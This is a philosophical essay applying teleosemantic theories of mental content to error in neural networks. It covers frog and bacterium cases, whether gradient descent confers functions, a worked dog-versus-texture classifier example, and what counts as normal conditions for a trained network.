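# Adversarial examples and hallucinations as misrepresentation: what teleosemantic theories say about error in neural networks

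## How can a representation be wrong, on a teleosemantic theory?

Teleosemantic theories in the philosophy of mind explain what a mental state is about by appeal to function, in the sense in which biologists attribute functions to hearts and kidneys. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published the first full versions in the mid-1980s. Fred Dretske arrived at a related view in the same years, and Karen Neander later developed a rival one. All of these theories rely on the fact that an organ can have a function and fail to perform it. If a brain state has the function of indicating some fact about the world, it too can fail, and this offers a promising account of what it means for the state to be wrong.

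Philosophers use *representation* for a state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The *content* of a representation is what it represents as being the case, and this determines when the representation is correct. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives the example of the sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris", which is true if Elvis did visit Paris and false if he did not. A *misrepresentation* is a representation whose content does not match how things are.

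An English sentence means what it does because English speakers understand it that way. But understanding a sentence is itself a mental state with content, and if every such state needed another to interpret it, the explanation would never end. Some states must therefore have content without being interpreted. Many philosophers think consciousness supplies this content. Teleosemanticists instead try to explain it using causes, correlations and histories, because these do not already contain meaning.

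### Why causes alone leave no room for error

Cats cause thoughts of cats, so perhaps a state represents cats simply because cats cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out the crude version of this idea: a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R.

Now suppose that Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. We would like to say that her thought is about cats and is false. But on the crude theory, because small foxes as well as cats now cause the state, its content is that a cat or a small fox is present, which makes her thought true. The same happens with any other apparent mistake, since whatever causes the state becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the content, and Jerry Fodor's work made it famous.

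Most writers on the subject hold that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent anything. A state that could never be false does not distinguish one way the world might be from another.

A tighter link between state and world does not explain error either. Dretske defined one such link, which he called *indication*. An event of type R indicates that C obtains when C does obtain and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Because R cannot indicate C when C does not obtain, indication can never be wrong. This is why Dretske defined a representation as something with the *function* of indicating.

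Another repair is to say that the content of Joan's state is whatever causes it in certain privileged circumstances, where only cats do. Her thought is then false when a fox causes it outside those circumstances. But it is hard to say what makes the circumstances privileged. If they are the ones in which Joan gets cats right, the explanation is circular, because getting cats right already depends on the state's content. Functions could provide a standard that doesn't presuppose content in this way, provided that we can say what a function is.

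### Functions and Normal conditions

A *selected function* of an item is an effect that explains why the item was kept or copied in the past. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and takes up room in the chest, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts left descendants with hearts, so pumping is the heart's selected function. Millikan calls this a "proper function".

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives two ways an item can acquire a proper function. It may be a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and exist because they performed it. Or it may be the product of a device that has that function and normally performs it by making such items. The second way allows entirely new things to have functions. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, illustrates it with identical twins, a violinist with callouses on the fingertips of the left hand and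 a clarinettist with callouses on the side of the right thumb. The same genes produced both sets of callouses, but each callous has the function of protecting the skin beneath it. A thought that nobody has had before can get its function in the same way, from the mechanisms that form thoughts. Several authors also count learning as a kind of selection, though whether training an artificial network qualifies is a further question.

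An advantage of defining function by history is that an item can have a function it is unable to perform. Pumping is still the function of a diseased heart that cannot pump, which is why the heart is diseased and not just different. Robert Cummins instead defines an item's function by what it can currently contribute to the workings of a larger system. On that definition, a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping, so it is not failing to do anything.

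Donald Davidson's Swampman is probably the most quoted objection to teleosemantics. Swampman is a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person that forms by cosmic accident, and it would talk and seem to mean what it said. But it has no ancestors and nothing designed it, so on Millikan's definition its heart has no function and its brain states represent nothing. Millikan accepts this result and compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but is something else. Others have adopted definitions of function that depend less on history, or not at all. The case also shows how much the theory depends on history, since no part of the double could be defective if no part had a function.

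Functions do not depend on frequent success either. Nearly every sperm cell dies without fertilising an egg, but the function of sperm is still to fertilise eggs, because the few cells that did so explain why sperm exist.

Millikan's *Normal conditions* are the circumstances that explain how an item performed its function on the past occasions that led to its selection. She often capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from the everyday word. For a heart, these conditions include an intact body and a supply of oxygenated blood, as Mendelovici (2016) summarizes in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*. For a sperm cell, they include an ovum within reach. Most sperm never come near an ovum, so most are never in the Normal conditions for performing their function.

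Millikan takes as her standard the conditions in which the dispositions of mice did in fact help mice to survive. She rejects average conditions using the example of a mouse called Amos. If every other mouse were thrown into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of a vacuum, in which Amos would mainly be disposed to explode. The best possible conditions are no better as a standard, since for a mouse they would include a world without cats. Appealing to "conditions in which the mouse works properly" would be circular.

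### From function to content

So far the main theories agree, more or less. They part over which function settles the content of a state.

On Dretske's view, the relevant function belongs to the state itself, which represents what it has the function of indicating. He discusses a marine bacterium that cannot tolerate oxygen. Its internal magnets, called *magnetosomes*, align with the earth's magnetic field and so steer it down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby makes the bacterium swim upwards to its death. Dretske saw that whether this is misrepresentation depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. If they have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free sediment lies, the bar magnet has produced an error, but if they have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, they are correct. Selection cannot settle which description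 is right, because it favoured magnets that indicated the sediment *by* indicating the field. Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant fact, but whether this solves the problem is disputed.

Millikan starts from how a representation is used. On her account, a representation always stands between a *producer*, the mechanism that makes it, and a *consumer*, the mechanism that uses it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to cooperate. Producer and consumer can be separate animals. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. The function of diving is to escape harm. The content of the splash depends on what relation between splashes and the world explains why diving helped beavers escape on the past occasions when it did. On those occasions, a splash at a given place and time went with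 danger at that place and time. That relation is the rule for all possible splashes, including ones no beaver has yet made, so a splash without danger is false.

The rule can be more complex. In the honeybee's waggle dance, the length and direction of part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so different dances have different contents. Millikan distinguishes this correspondence from the other conditions bees need to find nectar. If a dance sends bees to an empty spot and a strong wind blows them onto nectar, the dance is still false. A successful flight also depends on there being no eclipse and no bee-eater lying in wait, but the dance represents neither condition, because bees cannot vary it with eclipses or bee-eaters. Representation requires systematic variation that a consumer can use. Millikan's theory also places a modest requirement on the producer, although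 readers often describe it as if the consumer alone fixed content. The producer must have had a method of getting the correspondence right that worked under at least some conditions, but it need not usually succeed.

Papineau holds a similar view. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve some end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain call, and looking up is useful if an eagle is coming, so the call represents an eagle, even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. The disjunction problem does not arise, because this theory does not derive content from a list of causes.

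Neander explains content by the functions of the system that produces a representation. On her account, a sensory system has functions to *respond*, that is, to enter a given state because of a given feature of the environment. If selection favoured a visual system because it went into a certain state in response to red things, that state represents red. Neander adds a second condition to deal with the difficulty over the bacterium's magnets. Selection for responding to red things is also selection for responding to the light they reflect, but the system responded to the light as a means of responding to the red things, not the other way round. So the state represents the redness of the object and not the light.

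### The frog and the pellet

Teleosemantic theories disagree about whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, and no other animal example has done more to show how much they differ. Certain cells in a frog's visual system become active when something small, dark and moving crosses its view, and the frog shoots out its tongue. In a pond this usually gets it a fly. If an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past it instead, the frog snaps at that too, though nothing is wrong with its eyes, brain or tongue.

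On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as food. The consumer of the frog's visual state is its prey-catching mechanism, whose function is to supply food. When snapping fed the frog's ancestors, the state corresponded to food where the tongue went. The state's content is therefore roughly that there is frog food there, which is false when the object is a pellet.

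Papineau reaches the same verdict but gives the frog's state a slightly different content. Fodor objected that the frog's visual system could just as well be for detecting small dark things as for detecting insects. Papineau replies that no frog gained anything by catching a speck of dirt. One might respond that no frog gained anything by catching an insect it could not digest either, so perhaps the state represents a source of nutrients, or even an aid to reproduction. To block this, Papineau borrows from Neander the idea of a *specific* function, the most immediate effect that a component contributes. Pumping is specific to the heart, which shares the function of circulating oxygen with the lungs. Catching insects is likewise specific to the prey-catching system, while other organs digest them, so Papineau concludes that the state represents a flying insect in a certain direction.

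On Neander's own theory, the frog's visual state is accurate even though the pellet is not food. The frog's visual system never responded to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had. Selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things because they were food often enough, and the pellet is small, dark and moving. A review of Neander's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the same contrast between a content like "this is food", which comes from the consumer's function, and a content like "this is a small dark moving thing", which comes from the producer's.

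Intuition does not settle what the frog represents, so *How Frogs See the World* proposes a test instead: the right content is the one that figures in the best scientific explanations of what the animal does. According to the paper, Millikan's theory fails this test because the content it assigns leaves out the features small, dark and moving. Neander had similarly argued that explanations in vision science start with a thing's visible surface and reach its deeper properties later. This is a good reason to prefer Neander's content for explaining how a frog picks out its target, but a weaker one for explaining why snapping has kept frogs alive, since small dark things that are not food have contributed nothing to that.

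Millikan's and Neander's theories also disagree about Paul Pietroski's kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a state that red things trigger, along with a liking for it. Kimu with the mutation climb hills to look at the sunrise, escape the snorf without knowing it, and multiply. On Millikan's theory, the state represents something like the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this incredible, because the kimu would happily walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. Papineau answers that the intuition depends on details tacitly added to the story. If the kimu used the state only for this one escape, "snorf-free" would be a reasonable reading of it. If they also used it to find apples and avoid blood, red would be what made all of those behaviours succeed, and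 an output-based theory could also assign the content red. This reply seems to me only half successful for the original kimu, who have just the one use for the state and would still walk up to the flag. But it does show that, on a consumer-based theory, a state's content can change with its range of uses even when its causes stay the same.

### Broken, out of place, or built to accept mistakes

A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs. The mechanism that once responded selectively no longer does. This is *malfunction* in the strict sense, in which a mechanism fails to do what it was selected to do because of a defect of its own. The frog misrepresents on all of the theories, since a hand is neither food nor a small, dark, moving thing.

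By contrast, the magnets in the bacterium beside the bar magnet work just as they did in its ancestors. But the method relied on the local field pointing towards the sediment, and here it doesn't. If the magnets represent the sediment at all, they misrepresent it without any malfunction. Neander's theory also allows for errors of this kind. A healthy human visual system can enter the state that represents red when nothing red is there, because of odd lighting or a contrast with neighbouring colours.

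A representation can be false even when its mechanism and setting are normal, as when a healthy vervet monkey in its ancestral forest gives the eagle call and there is no eagle. Papineau supposes, without vouching for the zoology, that vervets give this call on the slightest pretext. A false alarm wastes a glance, while missing an eagle may be fatal. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed eagle does 99, and let p be the probability that a dark shape is an eagle. Calling is the better policy whenever 99p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 1 in 100. Just above that threshold, about 99 in 100 calls are false. They are false even though calling is the best policy available, because the benefit that explains the calls came only from the occasions when there was an eagle.

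In Millikan's vocabulary, a Normal condition is missing for the monkeys as well as for the bacterium, because the presence of an eagle is a Normal condition for the listeners' success. The two cases differ in their history. The calling habit evolved in a world with clouds and spread in spite of them, whereas bar magnets played no part in the evolution of magnetosomes. The frog can be in either situation. If its state represents food, snapping at a drifting speck of dirt is an error that its ancestors also made and could tolerate, while a tank stocked only with pellets removes the conditions that made snapping worthwhile.

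"Error is malfunction" is too coarse a summary of teleosemantics. A sound mechanism can fail to fulfil its function, and false representations often arise this way. A damaged frog that snaps at everything will also sometimes snap at a fly, and be right. Papineau uses "malfunction" more widely than this strict sense allows. He rejects what he takes to be Neander's assumption, that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because the environment is unhelpful, and he blames it for her verdict on the frog. His choice of word matters less than his point that a healthy frog can be wrong about a passing speck of mud. Josefa Toribio also separates malfunction from misrepresentation, and she divides misrepresentation into a "mindless" kind, for which one cannot hold the system responsible, and a fuller kind that she calls cognitive error.

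On a teleosemantic theory, a type of representation can be false nearly every time it occurs, but only if it was successful in the past. Mendelovici considers representations that are wrong in the same way every time. If nothing is really coloured, for example, then every experience of a red tomato is false, even though such experiences are regular, useful and stable from one generation to the next. Teleosemantics seems unable to allow this. If the experience has always occurred with some other property of tomatoes, and responding to that property was what helped, then the experience represents that property and is true. The exception is when the environment changes. If a state acquired its content from things that have since vanished, it will be false on every occasion until further selection gives it a new content. Mendelovici counts the general restriction against the theory, while Marc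 Artiga, who defends teleosemantics, accepts the restriction but denies that it does any harm.

Beliefs that help *because* they are false seem harder for the theory to explain. Papineau considers the suggestion that most people overrate their social standing and are more enterprising as a result. If that is why the belief persists, its function seems to require that it be false. He answers that a belief can have two functions, just as large earlobes might both aid hearing and regulate heat. The inflated belief keeps up morale, but like any belief it also guides action towards whatever the person wants. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money, wrongly believing they are popular, will not win it. Papineau holds that the guiding function determines the belief's content.

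### Training, adversarial examples and hallucinations

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In an image classifier, the calculation turns a picture's pixel values into a score for each possible label. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developers feed the network examples drawn from a probability distribution called the *training distribution*, and a formula called the *loss* measures how far each output is from the desired one. An algorithm called *gradient descent* then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After a very large number of steps, the developers usually freeze the weights.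 The network then applies the same calculation to every input, and wrong answers no longer change it.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered or built to make a network give an output that people judge wrong. In the standard method, an attacker adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, in the direction that *raises* the loss, and keeps every change below a small limit. The altered picture can look unchanged to a person but receive a different label, often with a high score. The network is undamaged and performs the same calculation on the altered picture that gave the right answer on the original.

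A *hallucination* here is a fluent, plausible and false statement produced by a language model, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. The term comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there, and the analogy is loose. A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of writing (*pre-training*), then adjust it with human or automated feedback on its answers (*post-training*). A model can invent a court case without having received any misleading input.

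## What is a trained network supposed to detect?

On a teleosemantic theory, an image classifier can be wrong only if some state inside it has the function of indicating something. The classifier's developers choose the training images and the loss, but they do not set the weights by hand and usually cannot tell in advance what its internal states will respond to. If those states have functions, the functions most likely come from training.

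Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training does give networks functions. Training tends to retain weights that reduce the loss and to alter weights that don't. A trained network therefore has its weights because they reduced the loss, much as animals have hearts because hearts circulated blood. The argument also applies to individual weights, because gradient descent calculates each weight's effect on the loss separately. Under plain gradient descent, a weight that never affects the loss stays at its random starting value, so it acquires no function.

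### One network and no rivals

In natural selection, animals whose hearts pump better leave more descendants than others in their population. Gradient descent works on a single network, which has no rivals or offspring. Since Millikan's first route to a proper function depends on copies of earlier items, one may doubt that training gives a network any functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think that language models can represent the world, but even they find it unclear, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whether training involves the relevant kind of selection.

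Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a different contrast, that mutations are random while gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss. They think this doesn't matter, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That seems right, but it doesn't address the worry about copies.

A mathematical result bears on that worry more directly. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simple form of trial and error. Take one network, add a small random number to every weight, and compare the loss before and after. If the loss has not risen, keep the change. If it has risen by ΔU, keep the change only with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise go back to the old weights. Then repeat. As the random changes get smaller, the weights x come to follow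 the equation

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + noise,

where σ² is the variance of the changes and ∇U is the gradient of the loss. Averaging over many runs removes the noise and leaves ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The proof needs only one network at a time, not a population, and in simulations the match also held for changes of finite size.

So anyone who counts "try a variant and keep it if it does better" as selection will find it hard, though not impossible, to exclude gradient descent. In the trial-and-error procedure, each rejected variant existed briefly and did worse, whereas gradient descent calculates what a nearby variant would do without ever making one. A philosopher who thinks that functions depend on what actually happened could insist on this difference, but would then have to say that a network trained by trial and error has functions while one trained by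 gradient descent, with the same weights and the same average path through training, does not.

The more usual reply is that functions don't require copies, because learning can confer them too. Goldstein and Levinstein attribute to Dretske the view that a state represents that p if and only if it carries the information that p at the end of its learning period. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory of representation also allows learning to be enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes his view as allowing functions to come from evolution, learning, design, or anything else that stabilizes successful behaviour, provided that internal states reliably help guide that behaviour. A classifier that gets feedback on every training image fits this description well. If changing a single system could never confer functions, much of what people learn in a lifetime would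 have no function either.

The many choices that go into designing an AI system, which Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, may also give it functions, as design does for other artefacts. Developers also commonly train several versions of a network and release the one that does best on images held back from training. This process selects among rival networks, though not among particular units inside them.

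### The swamp-network

Suppose that a faulty disk fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained classifier. This swamp-network would label every picture just as the trained one does. But it has no history of training or design, so on a historical theory its states have no functions and cannot be right or wrong. The objection is that this can't be correct, since the two files are identical. The case is a version of Davidson's Swampman, and Landau and Keren think it isolates a central question about AI, namely whether content needs the right origin or can also arise from learning, design and a state's role in the system.

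One can accept the result, as Millikan does for Swampman, and it seems easier to accept here. A stain on a wall that happens to match a street map of Paris is not mistaken about a street the city has since closed, and an accidental file of numbers may be no different. But an ordinary copy of the trained network does inherit functions, because it exists as a result of what the original did.

Shea's answer is less strict. He agrees that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content, but holds that it would acquire some as it interacted with its surroundings, learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. A swamp-network classifier with frozen weights could not learn from feedback, so it would have to acquire its functions in another way, for instance if people kept using it because its labels were useful.

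Suppose that the accidental weights sit exactly where the loss is lowest, and that someone then trains the network. Every gradient is zero, so no weight moves. Yet the presence of these weights now has an explanation it lacked before, because training would have altered them if they had done worse. If persistence of this kind is enough for a function, the network has acquired content without changing. A historical theory makes functions depend on why something is still there, and that can change while the thing itself stays the same. The result is therefore consistent with historical theories, although some will take it as a refutation.

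A third option is to adopt Cummins's definition of function, which ignores history. The swamp-network then has the same functions as its twin, but this definition has trouble accounting for malfunction, as in the case of the diseased heart.

### Dog or dog texture?

Even if training confers functions, it is still unclear what a given state has the function of indicating. Correlation can't settle this. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple cell in the primary visual cortex, which responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. If representation were just correlation, the cell would simultaneously represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small element of a texture.

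A small classifier shows what training adds. Its developers train it on 500 pictures of dogs and 500 of cats. A certain furry texture appears in 475 of the dog pictures and 25 of the cat pictures. One unit fires when the texture is present. The network outputs "dog" when that unit fires and "cat" when it doesn't.

| | Texture present, output "dog" | Texture absent, output "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 dogs | 475 | 25 |
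| 500 cats | 25 | 475 |

The verdict was right on 950 images. If firing means that a dog is present and silence means that none is, the unit was wrong 50 times during training. If firing means that the dog texture is present, the unit was never wrong.

One way to choose is to ask which content explains why training kept the weights. Suppose t is 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't, and the network calculates the probability of "dog" as p = 1/(1 + e^(−(wt + b))), where w is the weight on the connection from the unit to the output and b is an adjustable constant. With the standard loss for this kind of output, each image contributes (p − y)t to the gradient for w, where y is 1 if the label is "dog" and 0 if it is "cat". Suppose w and b start at zero, so that p is 0.5 for every image. Images without the texture contribute nothing, since t is 0. Each of the 475 textured dogs contributes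 −0.5, and each of the 25 textured cats contributes +0.5. The total is −225, and w grows because gradient descent moves against the gradient. w stops growing when p reaches 0.95 for textured images, because the contributions then cancel.

The weight grew because textured dogs outnumbered textured cats by 450. If the texture had appeared in 250 dogs and 250 cats, the sum would have been zero and w would not have changed, even though the unit would have responded to the texture in the same way. This favours "dog" as what the unit is supposed to detect. But the unit's response to the texture is also part of the explanation, because a unit that fired at random would have fired on about as many cats as dogs, and its weight would not have grown. Training kept the weight because responding to the texture was usually a way of responding to dogs.

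The frog's snapping has the same structure, and the theories divide in the same way. On a theory like Millikan's or Papineau's, the unit plausibly represents a dog, because the output it causes succeeded only when a dog was present. On Neander's theory, it plausibly represents the texture, because nothing in the network was ever sensitive to what makes an animal a dog. Dretske's learning-period account gives the same result as Neander's here, because it requires that what the unit represents have a probability of 1 given that the unit fires. At the end of training, that probability is 1 for the texture but only 475/500, or 0.95, for a dog.

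The 50 failures are some evidence for "dog" over "dog texture". By the end of training, the loss on each of them is about 3.0, compared with about 0.05 on each of the other 950 images. If the unit's function were just to report the texture, it would have performed that function perfectly even on the images with high loss. A defender of "dog texture" can reply that the loss measures error in the network's output, not in the unit. The unit may have reported the texture correctly, and the rest of the network may have wrongly inferred from it that the image showed a dog.

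### When the texture and the dogs never come apart

Now suppose that the texture appears in all 500 dog images and in none of the cat images. The network is right on all 1,000 images. The unit was never wrong in training, whether it means "dog" or "dog texture". On Dretske's definition, it carries both pieces of information.

The gradient is now the same whether the network is trained to detect dogs or the texture. Replacing the label "dog" with "textured" and "cat" with "not textured" leaves every y unchanged, so every contribution (p − y)t also stays the same. A network trained to detect dogs and one trained to detect the texture would end up with identical weights if they started from the same weights and received the images in the same order. In the earlier version, the relabelling would have changed y for 50 of the images.

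If dogs and the feature that accompanied them in the training images had appeared separately, the loss would probably have favoured detecting dogs. This is because the people who labelled the pictures looked at the animals, not because of anything in the images, labels and weights. So anyone who uses this counterfactual to argue that the network is supposed to detect dogs is already relying on the purpose of the labels.

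There are many more candidates than these two. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. It learned from one pile of photographs with stop signs and another without them. They argue that the training shows only that the network responds to some structural property S, which most photographs in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S may be too complicated for any human to grasp. It may also be one of the non-robust features that matter for adversarial examples. Two networks trained on the same photographs with some randomness in the method can classify new cases differently, which suggests that they respond to different properties. Landau and Keren also report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a network's activity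 and a given property grows with the size of the network.

The difficulty remains even if we treat StopSignDetector's blinking simply as evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire, and say nothing about what the blinking means. Cappelen and Dever object that the blinking would then have to be a *reliable* sign, and that a match between S and stop signs in the training photographs is not enough to show that it is. They may be asking a little too much. If the network also does well on new photographs from the same source, that is a reason to trust it on more photographs from that source. But it is a much weaker reason to trust it on other kinds of pictures, and anyone relying on the evidence still needs to know what S is.

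### The unit, the output and the word on the screen

The question "What does the network represent?" can be about the unit in the middle of the network, the output number p, or the word "dog" that appears on the user's screen. These need not have the same content, and a mistake in one need not be a mistake in the others.

The word "dog" on a classifier's screen gets its meaning from English speakers. A programmer could make the screen show "chien" or even "cat" instead without changing anything inside the network. If it showed "cat", nearly every dog would be mislabeled. A false label therefore doesn't establish that any state of the network misrepresents.

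The output has a much closer connection to the labels, since the loss compares the two directly, but that doesn't settle its content either. If p is a probability, 0.95 is exactly the right value for the textured pictures in the first version of the example, because 95 in 100 of them show dogs. On this reading, the output is not false about the 25 textured cats, just as a forecast of a 95 per cent chance of rain is not false on a dry day. The error appears only when someone, or some further rule, turns 0.95 into the verdict "dog".

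A unit in the middle of the network has no label to compare its output with. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank customer, Lucie, who receives a poor credit score of 550 from a neural network called SmartCredit. She points to a neuron halfway through the calculation, which has produced the number 13,483, and asks what that number represents about her. The bank replies that it represents nothing in particular and that only the network as a whole represents anything. This may be true of many units, but it would be surprising if it were true of all of them, since some, like the texture unit, respond to a recognizable pattern and have a steady effect on the output.

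### What could choose between the contents?

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever cause explains how it reduced the loss. In the first version of the dog example, there are two such causes at different distances. The texture makes the unit fire, and the dog, through the label, makes the firing reduce the loss. Other causes, such as the light from the fur and the pattern of pixels, lie between the fur and the unit. Neander's theory gives a reason to exclude the light and the pixels, because the network responds to them as a means of responding to the fur. It is less clear whether to exclude the fur too, as a means of responding to the dog. If the texture and dogs are perfectly correlated, the proposal cannot pick between them without facts from outside the training record.

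Another proposal is to define what the unit is supposed to detect by what the network's later layers need from it. Millikan would call those layers the unit's consumer, and Landau and Keren stress that the content of a state depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. This proposal requires evidence that the later layers use the state at all. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program used the network's internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That showed only that the activity contained the information. When the researchers altered the activity to match a different board, the network's choice of moves changed too, which showed that later steps relied on the information. The same method would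 confirm that the output depends on the texture unit, since forcing the unit to fire for a picture of a cat would produce the verdict "dog". But it would not show whether the false message was "dog" or "dog texture", because the output would change either way.

Shea's account helps decide what the unit represents if we already know the network's task. If the task is to label dogs, the network succeeded on 950 images because the unit's firing correlated with dogs, and its correlation with the texture matters only because the texture also correlated with dogs. This supports "dog" as the unit's content. But if dogs and the texture are perfectly correlated, we can also describe the same successes as labelling textured things, so we have to determine the task before we can say what the unit represents.

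The range of a unit's uses also matters, as it did in Papineau's reply about the colour-blind kimu. Suppose a larger classifier also has the labels "wolf" and "fur coat", and the texture unit raises the scores for both as well as for "dog". The texture explains why the unit helped with all three labels, and no single kind of animal does, so "furry texture" becomes the better candidate for its content. In a classifier with many labels, most intermediate units probably contribute to many outputs, and contents like textures and edges will often fit them better than kinds of object. The argument for "dog" is stronger in the two-label classifier, where the unit has only one use.

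*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis (2026)* raises a difficulty for any appeal to use. When selection favours a state because it guides behaviour, the state already belongs to an organization that uses it, so teleosemantics seems to assume this use when explaining how representation first arises. In a network, the later layer also "uses" the unit before the unit's output is useful, though only in the thin sense of multiplying that output by a weight w. The pressure on the unit's firing is (p − y)w, so it depends on this weight. If w starts slightly above zero, dog pictures push the unit towards firing. If it starts slightly below, cat pictures do, and the unit may become a cat detector. But the paper does not direct its objection at teleosemantics as a theory of what existing representations mean, and the dog example requires only that theory.

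The remaining proposal is that the content depends on what the labels were for. The people who labelled the images wrote "dog" to record dogs, not textures, so the output can represent dogs even though the two were perfectly correlated. The proposal also distinguishes between contents that fit the loss equally well. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and training reduced the gap between its scores and theirs. If the assessors had underrated everyone from a certain district, repeating their mistake would lower the loss. SmartCredit's scores for applicants from that district would then be accurate if they represent the score an assessor would give, but false if they represent creditworthiness, which is what the bank collected the assessors' scores for.

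Some will object that this makes the network's content depend on human intentions, which already have content. The objection is weaker than it looks, because teleosemantics has a separate account of intentions, and Millikan's second route lets a thing get its function from the device that made it. But we still have to decide whose purposes count. Cappelen and Dever raise this issue while discussing what makes an output apply a property to something. They list the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the AI system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together, but don't choose among them. The designers and users of a dog classifier will mostly want the same thing, while a system's "survival" might depend only on its score on a test set.

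The purpose of the labels helps much less in settling the content of the unit in the middle, because nobody designed that unit to do anything in particular. The designers wanted the network to detect dogs and left gradient descent to find the means. "Dog" is therefore the most defensible content for the output, while a unit with many uses probably represents something like the texture. If a unit has only one use and a perfect record, a teleosemanticist may have to accept that its content is indeterminate between "dog" and "dog texture". Such a unit can still be wrong, since firing at an empty lawn is an error on both readings. If it fires at a cat with the texture, it is wrong only on the "dog" reading, and there may be no further fact about which reading is correct.

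## What are normal conditions for a network trained on a fixed distribution?

A tree usually adds one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings comes from a tree that lived for twelve years. In a very bad year the tree may add no ring, which makes the count too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to explain Dennis Stampe's 1977 idea that n rings mean n years if conditions are normal. A dog classifier seems to need a similar proviso. If it calls a dog a cat because of grease on the lens, we want to say that conditions were not normal. But normal conditions are much less clear for a network than for a tree, where most people know roughly what a normal year is.

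Teleosemantic theories need to specify a network's Normal conditions for two reasons. First, on a theory like Millikan's, the content of a state depends on what it corresponded to when its use succeeded under those conditions. Second, the conditions distinguish kinds of false verdict. A false verdict may be a mistake that training tolerated, like the vervet monkey's false alarm, or it may result from a setting in which the network's method no longer works, as when a bar magnet misdirects the bacterium.

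On Millikan's theory, the presence of a dog is one of the Normal conditions for the success of the output "dog". Every false "dog" would then occur in abnormal conditions, and there would be no distinction between the two kinds of error. Robert Cummins's book chapter *Adaptational Role* explains how Millikan's theory separates what a representation is about from the rest of what success requires. For the bee dance, the flowers are a *basic factor*, while daylight and the absence of predators are *background conditions*. Cummins compares this to the law for a simple pendulum, T = 2π√(l/g), which gives the period T from the length l and gravity g. One can start with this law and then add the effects of friction and air resistance, but one can't start with friction and add the length. For the output "dog", the dog is the basic factor. We still need to know which background conditions count as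 normal.

### The training images and the training distribution

Limiting normal conditions to the training images seems too narrow, even though only those images changed the weights. Under that limit, a network that correctly labels a new photograph of a dog has succeeded in abnormal conditions, and every future photograph is like the bar magnet. A list of training images also doesn't explain why the network succeeded on them. If it labeled one correctly because the dog's fur was in focus and well lit, the same can be true of a picture that nobody has taken yet.

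A machine-learning researcher would probably choose the training distribution instead. The network should do about as well on new images drawn in the same way as it did on the images the developers held back. But the images do not determine which distribution they came from. A thousand pet photographs may be a sample of the pictures on one website, pictures taken with phones, or pictures from a particular year, and a new photograph can belong to one of these distributions and not to another. The developers' sampling procedure may determine which distribution is the right one, but the network's weights would be the same whichever we chose.

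A distribution also gives only the probability of each picture, so we need a threshold to decide which pictures are normal. Suppose we count a kind of scene as abnormal if it appears in fewer than 1 in 10,000 pet photographs. If 1 in 20,000 shows a dog on a surfboard, that scene is abnormal. If surfing dogs become common enough in the next sample to pass the threshold, the scene will be normal, though nothing about the fur, the light or the network's calculation needs to have changed. Without a threshold, almost any picture counts as normal, because even very strange photographs have some small probability.

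### The setting the designers had in mind

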